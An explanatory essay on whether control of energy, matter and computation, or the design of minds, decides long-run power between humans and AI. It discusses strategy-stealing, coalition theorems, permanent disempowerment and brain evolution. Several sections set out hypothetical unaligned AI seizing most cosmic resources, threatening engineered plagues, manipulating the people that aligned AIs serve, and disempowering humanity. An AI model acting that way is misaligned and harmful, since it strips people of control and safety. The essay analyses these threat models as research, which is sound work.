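# Whether control of energy, matter and computation decides long-run power between humans and AI

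## What it means for power to follow resources

The long-run balance of power between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) is how much each would shape the future once technology has advanced as far as it can. One view is that this balance depends on how much energy, matter and computing hardware each controls. If every party can use the same best designs for minds and machines, no party can think or build better than another with the same resources, so differences in power come from differences in resources. A party with nine times the resources of another would then have about nine times the power, whether its members were people or machines.

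The claim that power follows resources combines a forecast about technology, a notion of power and an assumption about what extra resources make possible. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Technological maturity and superintelligence

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the capabilities that physics and economics allow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to expect it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as its scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease. A neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough to finish it. Today's funding decisions therefore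 affect only how soon a capability arrives.

Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might never develop a technology that is within reach, even though research continues in other areas. Research could also stop early, and then the conjecture might be true but irrelevant to what happens.

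He uses "technology" very broadly, to include language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running a meeting. A mature civilisation would therefore have the best methods of organising and supervising work as well as the best machines. But the conjecture only concerns what a civilisation as a whole can do, so a world could reach maturity while one party kept the best chip designs to itself. Equal access to designs is a further assumption, and much of the dispute depends on it.

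Superintelligence would presumably be among the mature capabilities. Bostrom's definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, covers any mind that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, because it excels at only one thing, but a human with enough technological enhancement could. The human side at maturity might therefore include enhanced people, or superintelligent machines that add to human power by faithfully carrying out human wishes. "AI" as a rival party means AI systems that pursue aims of their own.

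Greater intelligence is also not the same as greater power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had traced humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. Bostrom himself counts an AI's ability in an area such as hacking, strategy or technology research as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI would therefore lose its hacking superpower if everyone else acquired equally good defences, even if it got no worse at hacking.

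### Resources and power

A party's resource share is the fraction of all usable resources that it commands. Nearly all of those resources are beyond Earth, so a party that held the whole Earth and nothing else would have a share very close to zero. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's estimate that the matter and energy that space settlement might eventually make available could support at least 10^85 computational operations, enough to run 10^58 human lives as computer simulations.

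Power here means the ability to get what one wants against opposition. This is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition, given on the website Social Theory Applied, of power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Weber's definition leaves open what power rests on, which is what the whole disagreement is about.

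In *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023), Abizadeh separates three ideas that political theorists often treat as one. Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes. Power-over is a hold on other agents, such as the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. Power despite resistance is the ability to bring about an outcome even though somebody opposes it. A fleet that settles a distant galaxy before a rival does gets what it wants despite the rival, but it has not made the rival do anything. Abizadeh analyzes social power as a capacity to bring about outcomes with the help of some agents and despite the resistance of others. A party that owns a great deal may still depend on others being willing to operate what it owns.

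The definition should include opposition because succeeding without it takes comparatively little capability. According to the reading-group summary, Bostrom concludes that a patient, prudent and internally coordinated actor with no opponents would need only human intelligence to take over much of the accessible universe. If both humans and AIs are past that threshold, we can infer little about how they would fare against each other from what each could achieve alone.

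In theory, how well an agent gets what it wants can be measured. The essay *Measuring Optimization Power* takes an agent's ranking of possible outcomes and counts how many rank at least as high as the one it achieved. An agent that reaches the best millionth of the possibilities has hit a far smaller target than one that reaches the best tenth. Nobody can list and rank the possible futures of a galaxy, so this defines the idea precisely but provides no data.

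### Ability, control and welfare

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines a quick argument that humans will probably lose power because AI systems will gain it, and whenever one party gains power another loses it. Bales finds that this argument equivocates between power-to, the ability to achieve goals, and power over others. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to, because money, land, factories and energy are useful for almost any goal. Although illegitimate power over someone requires a loser, one party can gain power-to without another losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, and the patients gain abilities as well.

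He then distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination occurs when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to make good lives for themselves day to day, such as by finding food and shelter or forming social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation. One kind of loss can occur without the others. In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a galaxy-wide civilisation. People on Earth could live well and run their own affairs, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

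The question of who holds power can be separated from whether disempowerment would be bad, which Bales mostly sets aside. Ability is what a party can bring about, control is how far it directs other agents or the course of civilisation, and welfare is how well its members' lives go. A minute share of cosmic resources might support excellent human lives, but if power follows resources, it would give humans correspondingly little influence over everything else.

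One party's gain in ability most clearly becomes another's loss when it comes from acquiring resources. Bales notes that a new mining technology can enlarge the stock for everyone, whereas theft, or a rush for a limited stock, leaves somebody with less. At technological maturity, few better technologies are left to invent, so new mining technology can mostly no longer enlarge the stock. The stock is then large but finite, and a larger share for one party means a smaller share for others.

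How much this matters depends on what the parties want. Bales argues that AI systems with modest goals would need modest resources, and that the danger of large-scale deprivation comes mainly from systems whose goals extend over vast distances and times. He also doubts that very advanced systems would have much reason to control people, since they would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human anger. Such systems could still compete with humans for resources, and one could take most of the galaxy without controlling anyone.

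### A formula for the claim

The proportional view holds that, at technological maturity, power scales roughly in line with the resources commanded. On this view, if humans command nine times the resources that AIs do, they are roughly nine times as powerful, and the same holds for other ratios, whichever side has more.

A formula makes the assumptions easier to see. It is an aid to exposition, not an empirical law:

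power = d × R^a

R is the quantity of resources a party commands, and d is its design efficiency, the amount of useful thought or action it gets from one unit of resources. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a design that did the same thinking on 2 watts would have ten times the design efficiency, with energy as the unit. The scaling exponent a describes how power changes as resources grow. At a = 1, doubling R doubles power. At a = 0.5, doubling R raises power by only about 41%, and a party needs four times the resources to double its power. If a were above 1, large holdings would give more power per unit than small ones.

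Dividing one party's power by the other's gives the comparison:

human power ÷ AI power = (human d ÷ AI d) × (human R ÷ AI R)^a

The proportional view holds that, in this expression, design efficiency becomes equal for all parties and a is near 1. The first fraction then cancels, leaving only the ratio of resources. Paul Christiano's symmetry argument, that one party can copy another's way of gaining influence, gives one reason to expect equal efficiency. Physical limits on computation are relevant to both d and a.

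A similar measure already exists for states. The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks that total output overstates the strength of poor, populous countries. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book, describes how he corrects for this by multiplying gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person, which serves as a proxy for military efficiency. If two countries have equal output but one has four times the population, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's score. The parallel with d and R is loose, because the same output enters both terms. With population fixed, doubling GDP quadruples the score, as if a were 2. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies this "Beckley formula" to forecasts for 2035, but gives the result a weight of only 0.83% in its index.

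Suppose humans command 90% of all usable resources and AIs command 10%. With equal design efficiency and a = 1, humans are 90 ÷ 10 = 9 times as powerful as AIs. If AIs get 100 times as much from each unit of resources, the ratio falls to 9 ÷ 100 = 0.09, which makes AIs about 11 times as powerful as humans. If design efficiency is equal but a = 0.5, humans are √9 = 3 times as powerful as AIs.

By the same arithmetic, AI would exactly cancel the human lead if it were 9^a times as efficient, which is 9 times when a = 1 but only 3 times when a = 0.5. When the exponent is lower, the larger party's extra resources add less power, so a smaller advantage in efficiency is enough to overcome them.

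Predicting outcomes from relative strength requires a further assumption, which economists express as a contest success function. Calling humans "nine times as powerful" therefore doesn't by itself imply that they would prevail nine times in ten, or always. In a 1640 passage that Abizadeh quotes, Thomas Hobbes treated power as the excess of one man's strength over another's, because he reasoned that equal powers destroy each other when opposed. If only the excess counts, a party with 10% of resources has no power against a united 90%. On the proportional view, it keeps influence in line with its share.

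### Where the claim can fail

Design efficiency may stay unequal even at maturity. One party might keep the best designs secret, or humans might decline to use better designs they know of because they want people, rather than more efficient machines, to keep making the decisions.

The exponent may differ from 1, but the result then depends on who counts as a party. Suppose a = 0.5 and the human holdings are split into nine blocs, each as large as the AIs' holding. Each bloc then has as much power as the AIs. If the blocs could add their efforts, humans would lead by 9 to 1, not the 3 to 1 that the formula gives when they count as one party. An exponent well below 1 therefore makes sense only if something keeps efforts from adding up, such as problems that many minds cannot divide among themselves. An exponent above 1 requires a party to act as one, since a divided party loses the benefit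 of size.

R describes holdings at one moment, but holdings can change through trade, theft or war, or because one party expands faster. If AI holdings grew 1% a year faster than human holdings, a human lead of 9 to 1 would disappear in about 220 years, a short time on the scale of space settlement.

Finally, the people who own resources on paper may not control them. Suppose humans legally own 90% of all resources, but AI systems with their own aims direct 70 of those 90 percentage points, as well as the remaining 10. The formula should then use 20 for humans and 80 for AIs. With equal design efficiency and a = 1, the AIs are 4 times as powerful as the humans.

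The proportional view has two main rivals. One is that the design of a mind decides who holds power, so a sufficiently better mind can defeat a party with far larger holdings. The other is that power comes from control, meaning the ability to direct resources and the agents that operate them, which ownership does not guarantee. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, leans toward the second view, attributing real-world power to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate.

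## The case that resource shares decide

On both rival views, equal resources need not bring equal power. Defenders of the proportional view have to explain why they would, and the most developed explanation is based on symmetry. If two groups have equal resources and can use the same methods, neither has reason to expect more influence than the other. A party with nine times its rival's resources can then act as nine groups, each equal to the rival, and expect nine times as much influence.

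### A theorem about coalitions

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made this reasoning precise in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. She considers games in which n players divide a fixed prize. Each player chooses an action, and the rules then give each player a share, which can depend on everyone's actions and on X, an unknown fact about the world. In a unit-sum game, no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the rules don't depend on who the players are, so that when two players swap actions, they swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

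A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly at random. To apply the model to humans and AI, let each player stand for one equal unit of resources. A party with 99% of all resources is then a coalition of 99% of the players.

Taylor's main theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other coalitions' policies, this coalition has a policy that brings it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever X turns out to be. For example, half the players can secure an expected half of the prize (k = 2), and 99% of the players can secure an expected 99% (k = 100).

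In the proof, the larger coalition copies the smaller one's strategy. Suppose two of six players oppose the other four, so the larger coalition has two-thirds of the players and k = 3. The opposing pair tosses a coin, and both go left on heads and right on tails. The four split into two pairs, and each pair tosses its own coin and follows the same rule. Before the coins land, nothing distinguishes the three pairs. Since the rules don't depend on who the players are, each pair must have the same expected share. The shares add up to 1, so each pair expects a third and the larger coalition expects two-thirds.

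The quality of the opponents' plan makes no difference. If they always go left because they have correctly guessed something about X that makes left more rewarding, the copies go left too and gain just as much. Taylor studied the problem to learn whether AI systems with human values could keep their portion of the universe without good prior beliefs about facts such as X.

The larger coalition doesn't need to be better coordinated either. Each copy is a group the size of the opposing coalition, and it only has to coordinate internally because the copies act independently. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which makes it hard for a large group to keep a shared plan secret.

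Minorities get no such guarantee. Taylor proves this with another game, in which everyone names a number from 1 to 100 and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A coalition with 51% of the players can agree on a random number. An outsider has one chance in a hundred of matching it, so the coalition expects at least 99% of the prize. Symmetric rules therefore don't make influence proportional to size in general. The theorem's guarantee covers only majorities, so if AI systems held 90% of all resources, it would not cover humans.

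A majority can also end up with somewhat less than its exact share. In one five-player game, each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Three players form a coalition, and their two opponents pick different colours. If the coalition all picks the same colour, the opponent who picked the other colour takes everything. If it divides two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, and the coalition gets half. So 60% of the players can get no more than 50% of the prize. A commenter under Taylor's post noted that this can happen to coalitions with almost two-thirds of the players. The shortfall is tiny for very large majorities. A coalition with 98.5% of the players can still secure about 98.48% of the prize.

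The theorem is harder to apply to the real world than to prove, because the coalition has to know its opponents' policies and the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. Copying a rival's literal movements would be useless to someone on another continent. Taylor therefore interprets an "action" as a general method for turning circumstances into a plan, but she finds it unclear how anyone could work out such a method from a rival's behaviour.

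### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI that isn't trying to do what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control 99%. If the humans can act as 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by Taylor's argument they should expect 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano calls this premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has one that would gain the group a similar amount of flexible influence.

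Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. Christiano asks for flexible influence because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal, could build machinery suited to nothing else. Humans have to gain as much influence as such an AI while keeping their options open. He sees little difficulty in this for most ways of gathering resources, because an AI that works for people can make the same investments as an unaligned AI, with the money going into a different bank account.

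*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses an analogy to show why copying would matter so much. A hedge fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the competitor triples its money every year while the fund only doubles its own, the competitor overtakes it within six years and eventually has nearly all the wealth. But if the fund splits its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that use the competitor's methods, it should keep about 90% of the wealth. Copying fails if the fund can't work out what the competitor is doing or lacks the skills to do it.

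Christiano expects an aligned AI to find good strategies by whatever procedure its rival used to find them. The name "strategy-stealing" suggests instead that humans would watch an AI and imitate it, and one commenter on his essay objected that this would often be too late. A cowboy in a duel who sees that the winning strategy is to shoot first gains nothing by copying it. The term comes from game theory, where, as *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) explains, it refers to a proof about certain symmetric two-player games. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method, which is a contradiction. The proof does not involve either player observing or imitating the other. Christiano's approach avoids the need to know the rival's policy, which Taylor's proof requires, but it assumes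 that the two sides are equally good at finding strategies.

Christiano also thinks in terms of shares because he expects groups with different preferences to move, over time, toward efficient outcomes, in which no change would be better for everyone. Which efficient outcome they reach depends on how much weight each set of preferences carries. Present choices can change those weights, such as by moving resources between groups. They do much less to change the range of possible outcomes, which depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space sooner would bring more stars within reach, but astronomical changes take many millions of years, and today's decisions shift settlement by only decades. He makes an exception for human extinction, and he concedes that bargaining could break down and leave everyone worse off.

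Even so, he doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, but considers it a good enough approximation that people can act as if it were true and then examine the possible failures. The assumption also gives alignment researchers a more modest target. They need to build AI that lets its users compete on equal terms, and can leave the question of what humanity ultimately wants until later.

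*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. It argues that making the assumption true would be practically impossible, because it would require solving many other problems first. It also argues that Taylor's theorems are weak support for such a general claim, because they depend on conditions about coalition size and knowledge of the other players' strategies. But it defends strategy-stealing as a way of thinking about contests in which success depends mainly on one resource and the best use of that resource is obvious. On the proportional view, technological maturity would be such a contest.

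### Alignment, fragility and persuasion

Christiano regards a failure of alignment as the most important exception to the proportional view. If every sufficiently capable AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Humans with other goals would have to compete without the best available minds. The proportional view therefore depends on alignment as well as on access to technology, because a design that people can't safely use doesn't make them more efficient.

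Institutions could cause the same problem. Large organisations might be much more effective when they pursue something easy to measure, such as quarterly profit, which would give them an advantage that those pursuing other goals couldn't copy. Christiano worries less about this than about AI, partly because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than humans in the relevant sense.

Human bodies create another asymmetry. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that people need, and people couldn't make the same threat. Aligned AI systems have to keep people alive, both because people want to live and because they may need time to work out what else they want. Human bodies could also be an advantage, since machines depend on complex infrastructure that an enemy could attack. As a last resort, Christiano suggests, humans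 could go into cold storage and wake up after the danger had passed. Most people would hate this, and he thinks it almost certainly won't be necessary.

A rival could also change people's minds without harming them. If an AI's goal is to do what a particular person wants, anyone who manipulates that person also redirects the AI and all the resources it manages. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. But Christiano expects them to find this harder to accept than physical isolation, because it would cut them off from each other.

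Persuasion can favour some values even when no AI is involved. It might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. Supporters of the simple ideology could then grow by persuasion in a way that people with subtler values couldn't copy. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to debates about AI safety, with raising this problem. Christiano is reluctant to treat every change of mind as a loss, since people often endorse the arguments that changed their views. But he wouldn't be as tolerant if somebody had found the argument by searching through every possible argument for one that persuaded people.

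The rest of the list includes groups that coordinate unusually well, minorities that threaten to destroy everything, and humans who spend what an AI would save. Christiano adds that, besides copying, a large human majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, as governments do with criminals. This is a good answer to an open threat from a small rival, but the majority has to notice the threat in time and agree on a response, which is difficult if the rival is already manipulating the majority's members. It also implies that power isn't proportional to resources, because a majority that can suppress its rival gets more than its 99%, much as 51% of the players got nearly everything in Taylor's number game.

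### Can an AI defer to people and still compete?

Wei Dai raised another objection in the discussion under Christiano's essay. One way to make AI safe is to have it defer to its users, so that they can correct it or turn it off. But users make mistakes and plan badly for the long term, and an AI that goes along with their mistakes will do worse than one that applies superhuman planning to its own goals. He compares the user to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person may know that the program is taking the better positions, but can only respond by handing every move to another program that plays simply to win.

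Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind than "start a car company". A user might want the AI to acquire influence that the user can direct later, and to keep the user in control of it. The AI could get into a strong position first and ask the user afterwards what to do with it. If the user expects a rival's resources to prove more useful than their own, the AI serves the user best by gathering the same resources as the rival. Wei Dai still didn't see how an AI could match a superhuman planner if it relied on its user to judge which resources were worth having.

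The central disagreement is whether people can delegate the planning and keep control of what it produces. If they can, they lose little by deferring. If a person has to understand every important step before it is taken, humans will be permanently less efficient, and how much this matters depends on the size of their lead in resources. With a scaling exponent of 1 and 99% of resources, humans would still be about ten times as powerful as the AI at a tenth of its efficiency. With 60% of resources, they would fall behind once they were more than a third less efficient. These figures are for fixed holdings. If inefficiency also slowed the growth of human holdings, even a large lead could shrink, as it did for the hedge fund.

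### Whether the total is fixed

Taylor's proof also requires a fixed prize. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai objects that the real contest for the future does not have one, and illustrates this with a small game in which the more cautious player does best to surrender. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that if alignment were almost completely solved, the prize would be nearly fixed for people who care mostly about long-run resources. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached.

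Wei Dai thinks the exceptions are larger. War could destroy part of what the parties are competing for, and the possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever is willing to threaten it. Some uses of black holes might yield value that grows faster than the mass put into them, which would make the scaling exponent greater than 1. And rivals might use up much of what they own in a race to claim more, an idea he takes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*.

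He illustrates the race with a model of two galaxies. Each of two players owns half of the first galaxy, and they compete for the second by using up parts of the first. The second galaxy then goes to them in proportion to what each has spent. If a player spends c and the rival spends c′, the player ends up with

(0.5 − c) + c/(c + c′)

Each player does best by spending 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. The race destroys a quarter of all the resources and leaves the two players equal.

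With unequal players, the same model shows why the theorem needs a fixed total. Suppose one player starts with 90% of the first galaxy and the other with 10%. In equilibrium, the smaller player spends everything. If the larger player did the same, it would win 90% of the second galaxy and keep its 9 to 1 lead, but it would end up with only 0.9 of a galaxy. If it spends about 0.22 of a galaxy instead, it ends up with about 1.37 galaxies and the smaller player with 0.32, a lead of a little over 4 to 1. A larger player that cares about total resources therefore wouldn't copy the smaller one, even though copying would preserve its share.

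How far reality departs from a fixed total depends partly on the physics of launching spacecraft. Greenblatt suspects that a party could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it nothing, though he says he hasn't looked into this seriously. Another participant agreed, arguing that a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light gains almost nothing from going slightly faster. Wei Dai answered that rivals could spend the energy on more ships and armed escorts. He also suggested that settlement might proceed in short hops, with a new race starting from each settled galaxy. The theorem's condition nearly holds if Greenblatt is right, but smaller parties could gain on larger ones if Wei Dai is.

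### Matter as the lasting constraint

The symmetry argument assumes that both sides have equally good methods. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect this in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He thinks superintelligent AI would probably reach technological maturity long before it had settled the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies a civilisation from here could still reach despite cosmic expansion. Most of the resources would therefore go to parties that already had the best possible technology. If two civilisations from different parts of the universe met at a border, neither would have a technical advantage. The outcome would depend on their ability to claim territory and any reasons they had to give it up or share it.

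Nesov makes this point about alien civilisations, but his account of humanity's future rests on the same idea. At maturity, he says, the only lasting constraints are the amount of available matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. A superintelligent AI could design good medicine, housing and government with almost no effort. If such AIs let humanity survive at all, they would have no reason to provide for it badly, and people could live very well on a small allocation.

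Humans with a small share of resources couldn't keep growing, because a given quantity of matter supports only so much computation. Spreading a mind across several stars doesn't get around the limit, because signals take years to travel between them. To become as capable as the strongest AI, a human would need a comparable amount of matter, which humanity wouldn't have. The difference in resources would also matter more over time. Once the stars have burned out and the remaining sources of energy run down, a civilisation with a small stock would have to shrink or end earlier than one with a large stock. Nesov calls this condition permanent disempowerment. In Bales's terms, people would keep the ability to make good lives for themselves but would have little influence over civilisation as a whole.

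The reachable universe contains about 4 billion galaxies, a figure Nesov takes from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. On the proportional view, a humanity that received an entire galaxy would have one four-billionth of the total power. Nesov uses "humanity" to mean everything that develops out of present human civilisation, which might one day include few biological humans or none. So the limit would also apply to enhanced people and digital minds.

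Nesov's numbers also support Christiano's claim that delay changes little. He estimates that waiting would lose an average of one galaxy every few years. At one every three years, a 30-year delay would lose 10 galaxies out of 4 billion. Nesov concludes that humanity could postpone superintelligence for up to 1,000 years and give up almost nothing, but could lose nearly everything by building a rival too early. When asked for probabilities, he gave humanity perhaps a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the universe and a 20% chance of extinction. He allowed about 1% for futures that distort what people would want, which leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment. These are his rough guesses, and he doesn't derive them from a model.

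Most objections to Nesov concern whether AIs would let humans live. One reader thought his outcome was unstable, since AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share real power. Another pointed out that an AI in a hurry might turn the whole biosphere into computing hardware before it had any way to preserve people. Nesov agreed that his argument requires AIs to care about humanity at least a little. He added that even an AI willing to give humans very few resources could store genetic data and cultural records and recreate humanity later. Everyone now alive would die, but humanity would still have a future.

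A third reader borrowed an analogy from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For an AI enclosing the sun in solar collectors, leaving enough light for Earth would be like a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, but billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to every stranger. Nesov replied that billionaires face countless small requests and couldn't afford to grant them all, while humanity is a single, conspicuous case. The reader answered that people have often failed to protect indigenous peoples and endangered species when they could have. Nesov conceded that needing to give up only a little helps up to a point, and that the AIs would have to care about humanity in the first place. None of this counts against his claim about matter, because if the objectors are right, humanity would have no share of resources and no power.

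Another reader questioned whether intelligent beings must always want more, since many human traditions praise moderation. A different participant answered that moderate AIs probably wouldn't restrain greedy ones, which would then outgrow them. Somebody else observed that the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord, so the greediest don't always win. The reply was that laws and states make this possible, and that AIs would need similar institutions. Such institutions might leave humanity with a larger share than Nesov expects, but on his account humanity's capacity to grow would still depend on how much matter it received.

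## The case that the design of a mind decides

Nesov's argument assumes that at technological maturity everyone gets the same amount of thought from a given quantity of matter. People who think the design of a mind decides long-run power expect design efficiency, d, to stay unequal. Whether such a gap could last depends on what makes one mind better than another, and on whether extra resources can make up for a worse design.

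### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of another chapter of his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Its advantage over humans would resemble that of humans over other animals, or of people with a particular mental ability over people without it.

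Extra resources can make up for having fewer or slower minds more easily than for having minds that think less well. Twice the hardware runs twice as many minds, and greater numbers can make up for a lack of speed when the work divides into parts. Ten clerks can process as many forms in a day as one clerk who works ten times as fast. But a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Once technology matures, speed wouldn't give either side a lasting advantage, because anyone willing to run minds on the fastest hardware could do so. Quality of thought is harder to make up for, because if no member of a group can grasp an idea, it isn't obvious that a larger group would do any better.

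People disagree about how far numbers can substitute for quality in practice. One participant in the discussion of that chapter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. They blamed the way science is organised, which leaves most results unread. Someone who had done experiments on graphene replied that the easy discoveries are made first. Their first experiment had been simple, but each later one had to be far more complicated. A well-designed community of minds could overtake a much larger one if poor organisation is to blame, but if the problems are getting harder, better minds would run into the same difficulty as more minds.

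Bostrom also argues that the three forms differ only in what they can do directly, since each could eventually build the other two. This is a problem for the design view, because a large enough civilisation of ordinary minds would in time work out how to build better ones, and at maturity somebody has already done it. A gap in quality can then last only if one party can't get the best designs or won't use them.

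### Humans and chimpanzees

The main evidence that the quality of a mind brings power is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky uses this comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper about how quickly AI could improve itself. He was arguing partly against Hanson, who had modelled a future economy in which the number of human-level minds grows enormously while the minds themselves stay the same. Yudkowsky reasons that if numbers mattered most, ten chimpanzees could do one human's intellectual work, but no number of chimpanzees can.

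Yudkowsky therefore ranks ways to spend a fixed amount of computing power. Running more minds helps least, making minds larger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most. Speed beats numbers because a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow processors can't always replace a fast one, since some steps have to wait for others. He also mentions Garry Kasparov's chess game against "The World", a crowd that voted online on its moves. The crowd played far better than its average member would have but still lost. He calls the ranking informal and admits to some hand-waving about the value of larger brains.

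Humans' greater power supports the design view only if it comes from better design, and not just from having four times as much brain. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the change should have taken much less than five million years. He concludes that most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it processes information.

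Better algorithms would also explain why brains grew. A mutation that lets a brain do the same work with less energy should lead to a smaller brain if further thinking is of little use. The brains of human ancestors instead grew until they used about a fifth of the body's energy, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. On this account, design and resources multiply each other, as d and R do in the formula.

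Counts of brain cells weaken the inference from evolution. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. By cell count, at least, it is an enlarged primate brain rather than a new kind of brain. She has also argued that primates living on raw food can't eat enough to run so many neurons, and that cooking removed this limit. If she is right, brains may have grown slowly because energy was scarce, so the delay doesn't show that size was the easy part.

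Her work also shows how much design can matter. She calculates that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms, more than 20 times as much as ours. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for helping control movement. A count of cells doesn't reveal how they are connected or what they compute, so it can't rule out the better algorithms Yudkowsky has in mind. Humans differ from chimpanzees in both design and resources, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

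In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, the knowledge that builds up over generations. European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often starved where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued similarly that the capabilities of humans 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another participant replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

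Yudkowsky considers this explanation because it would make the human advantage a gain that can happen only once. Going from no accumulated knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. If so, an AI that shared knowledge much better than humans do would gain much less over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees. He replies that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture and individual intelligence depend on each other. He adds that the printing press brought enormous gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to explain if there was only one threshold. He also finds it very unlikely that humans have already crossed every important threshold, because the species is so young and its members can't add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own thought processes.

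If Henrich is right, however, humans got their advantage from accumulated knowledge, which everyone would have at maturity. Parties with the same knowledge would differ mainly in resources, unless the members of one party learned slowly. An AI system could copy a skill from another in moments, while a biological human would still need years of schooling.

Ernest Davis objects that earlier and larger gains in brain size brought no such power, and his objection applies even if the human advantage came entirely from design. Power may rise very little over a wide range of intelligence and then steeply over a narrow one. Humans passed through one steep stretch, but we can't infer from that whether there is another ahead. A mind far beyond the human level might be worth as much as a thousandfold advantage in resources, or only a twofold one.

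Technological maturity gives some reason to expect the smaller figure, because a smarter mind can no longer win by inventing a weapon its rival lacks. Yudkowsky discusses a similar possibility, in which a certain level of general intelligence is enough to understand everything useful that physics allows. He concedes that humans seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine, but he doesn't think this is strong evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless. Even at technological maturity, a more capable mind could still be better at planning, bargaining and deceiving.

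### If every mind can understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be qualitatively more intelligent than a human's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes humans as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks something similar holds for minds. On this view, quality superintelligence would be no different from speed superintelligence, because apart from what they have learned, two universal explainers can differ only in speed and memory. People can use machines to increase both.

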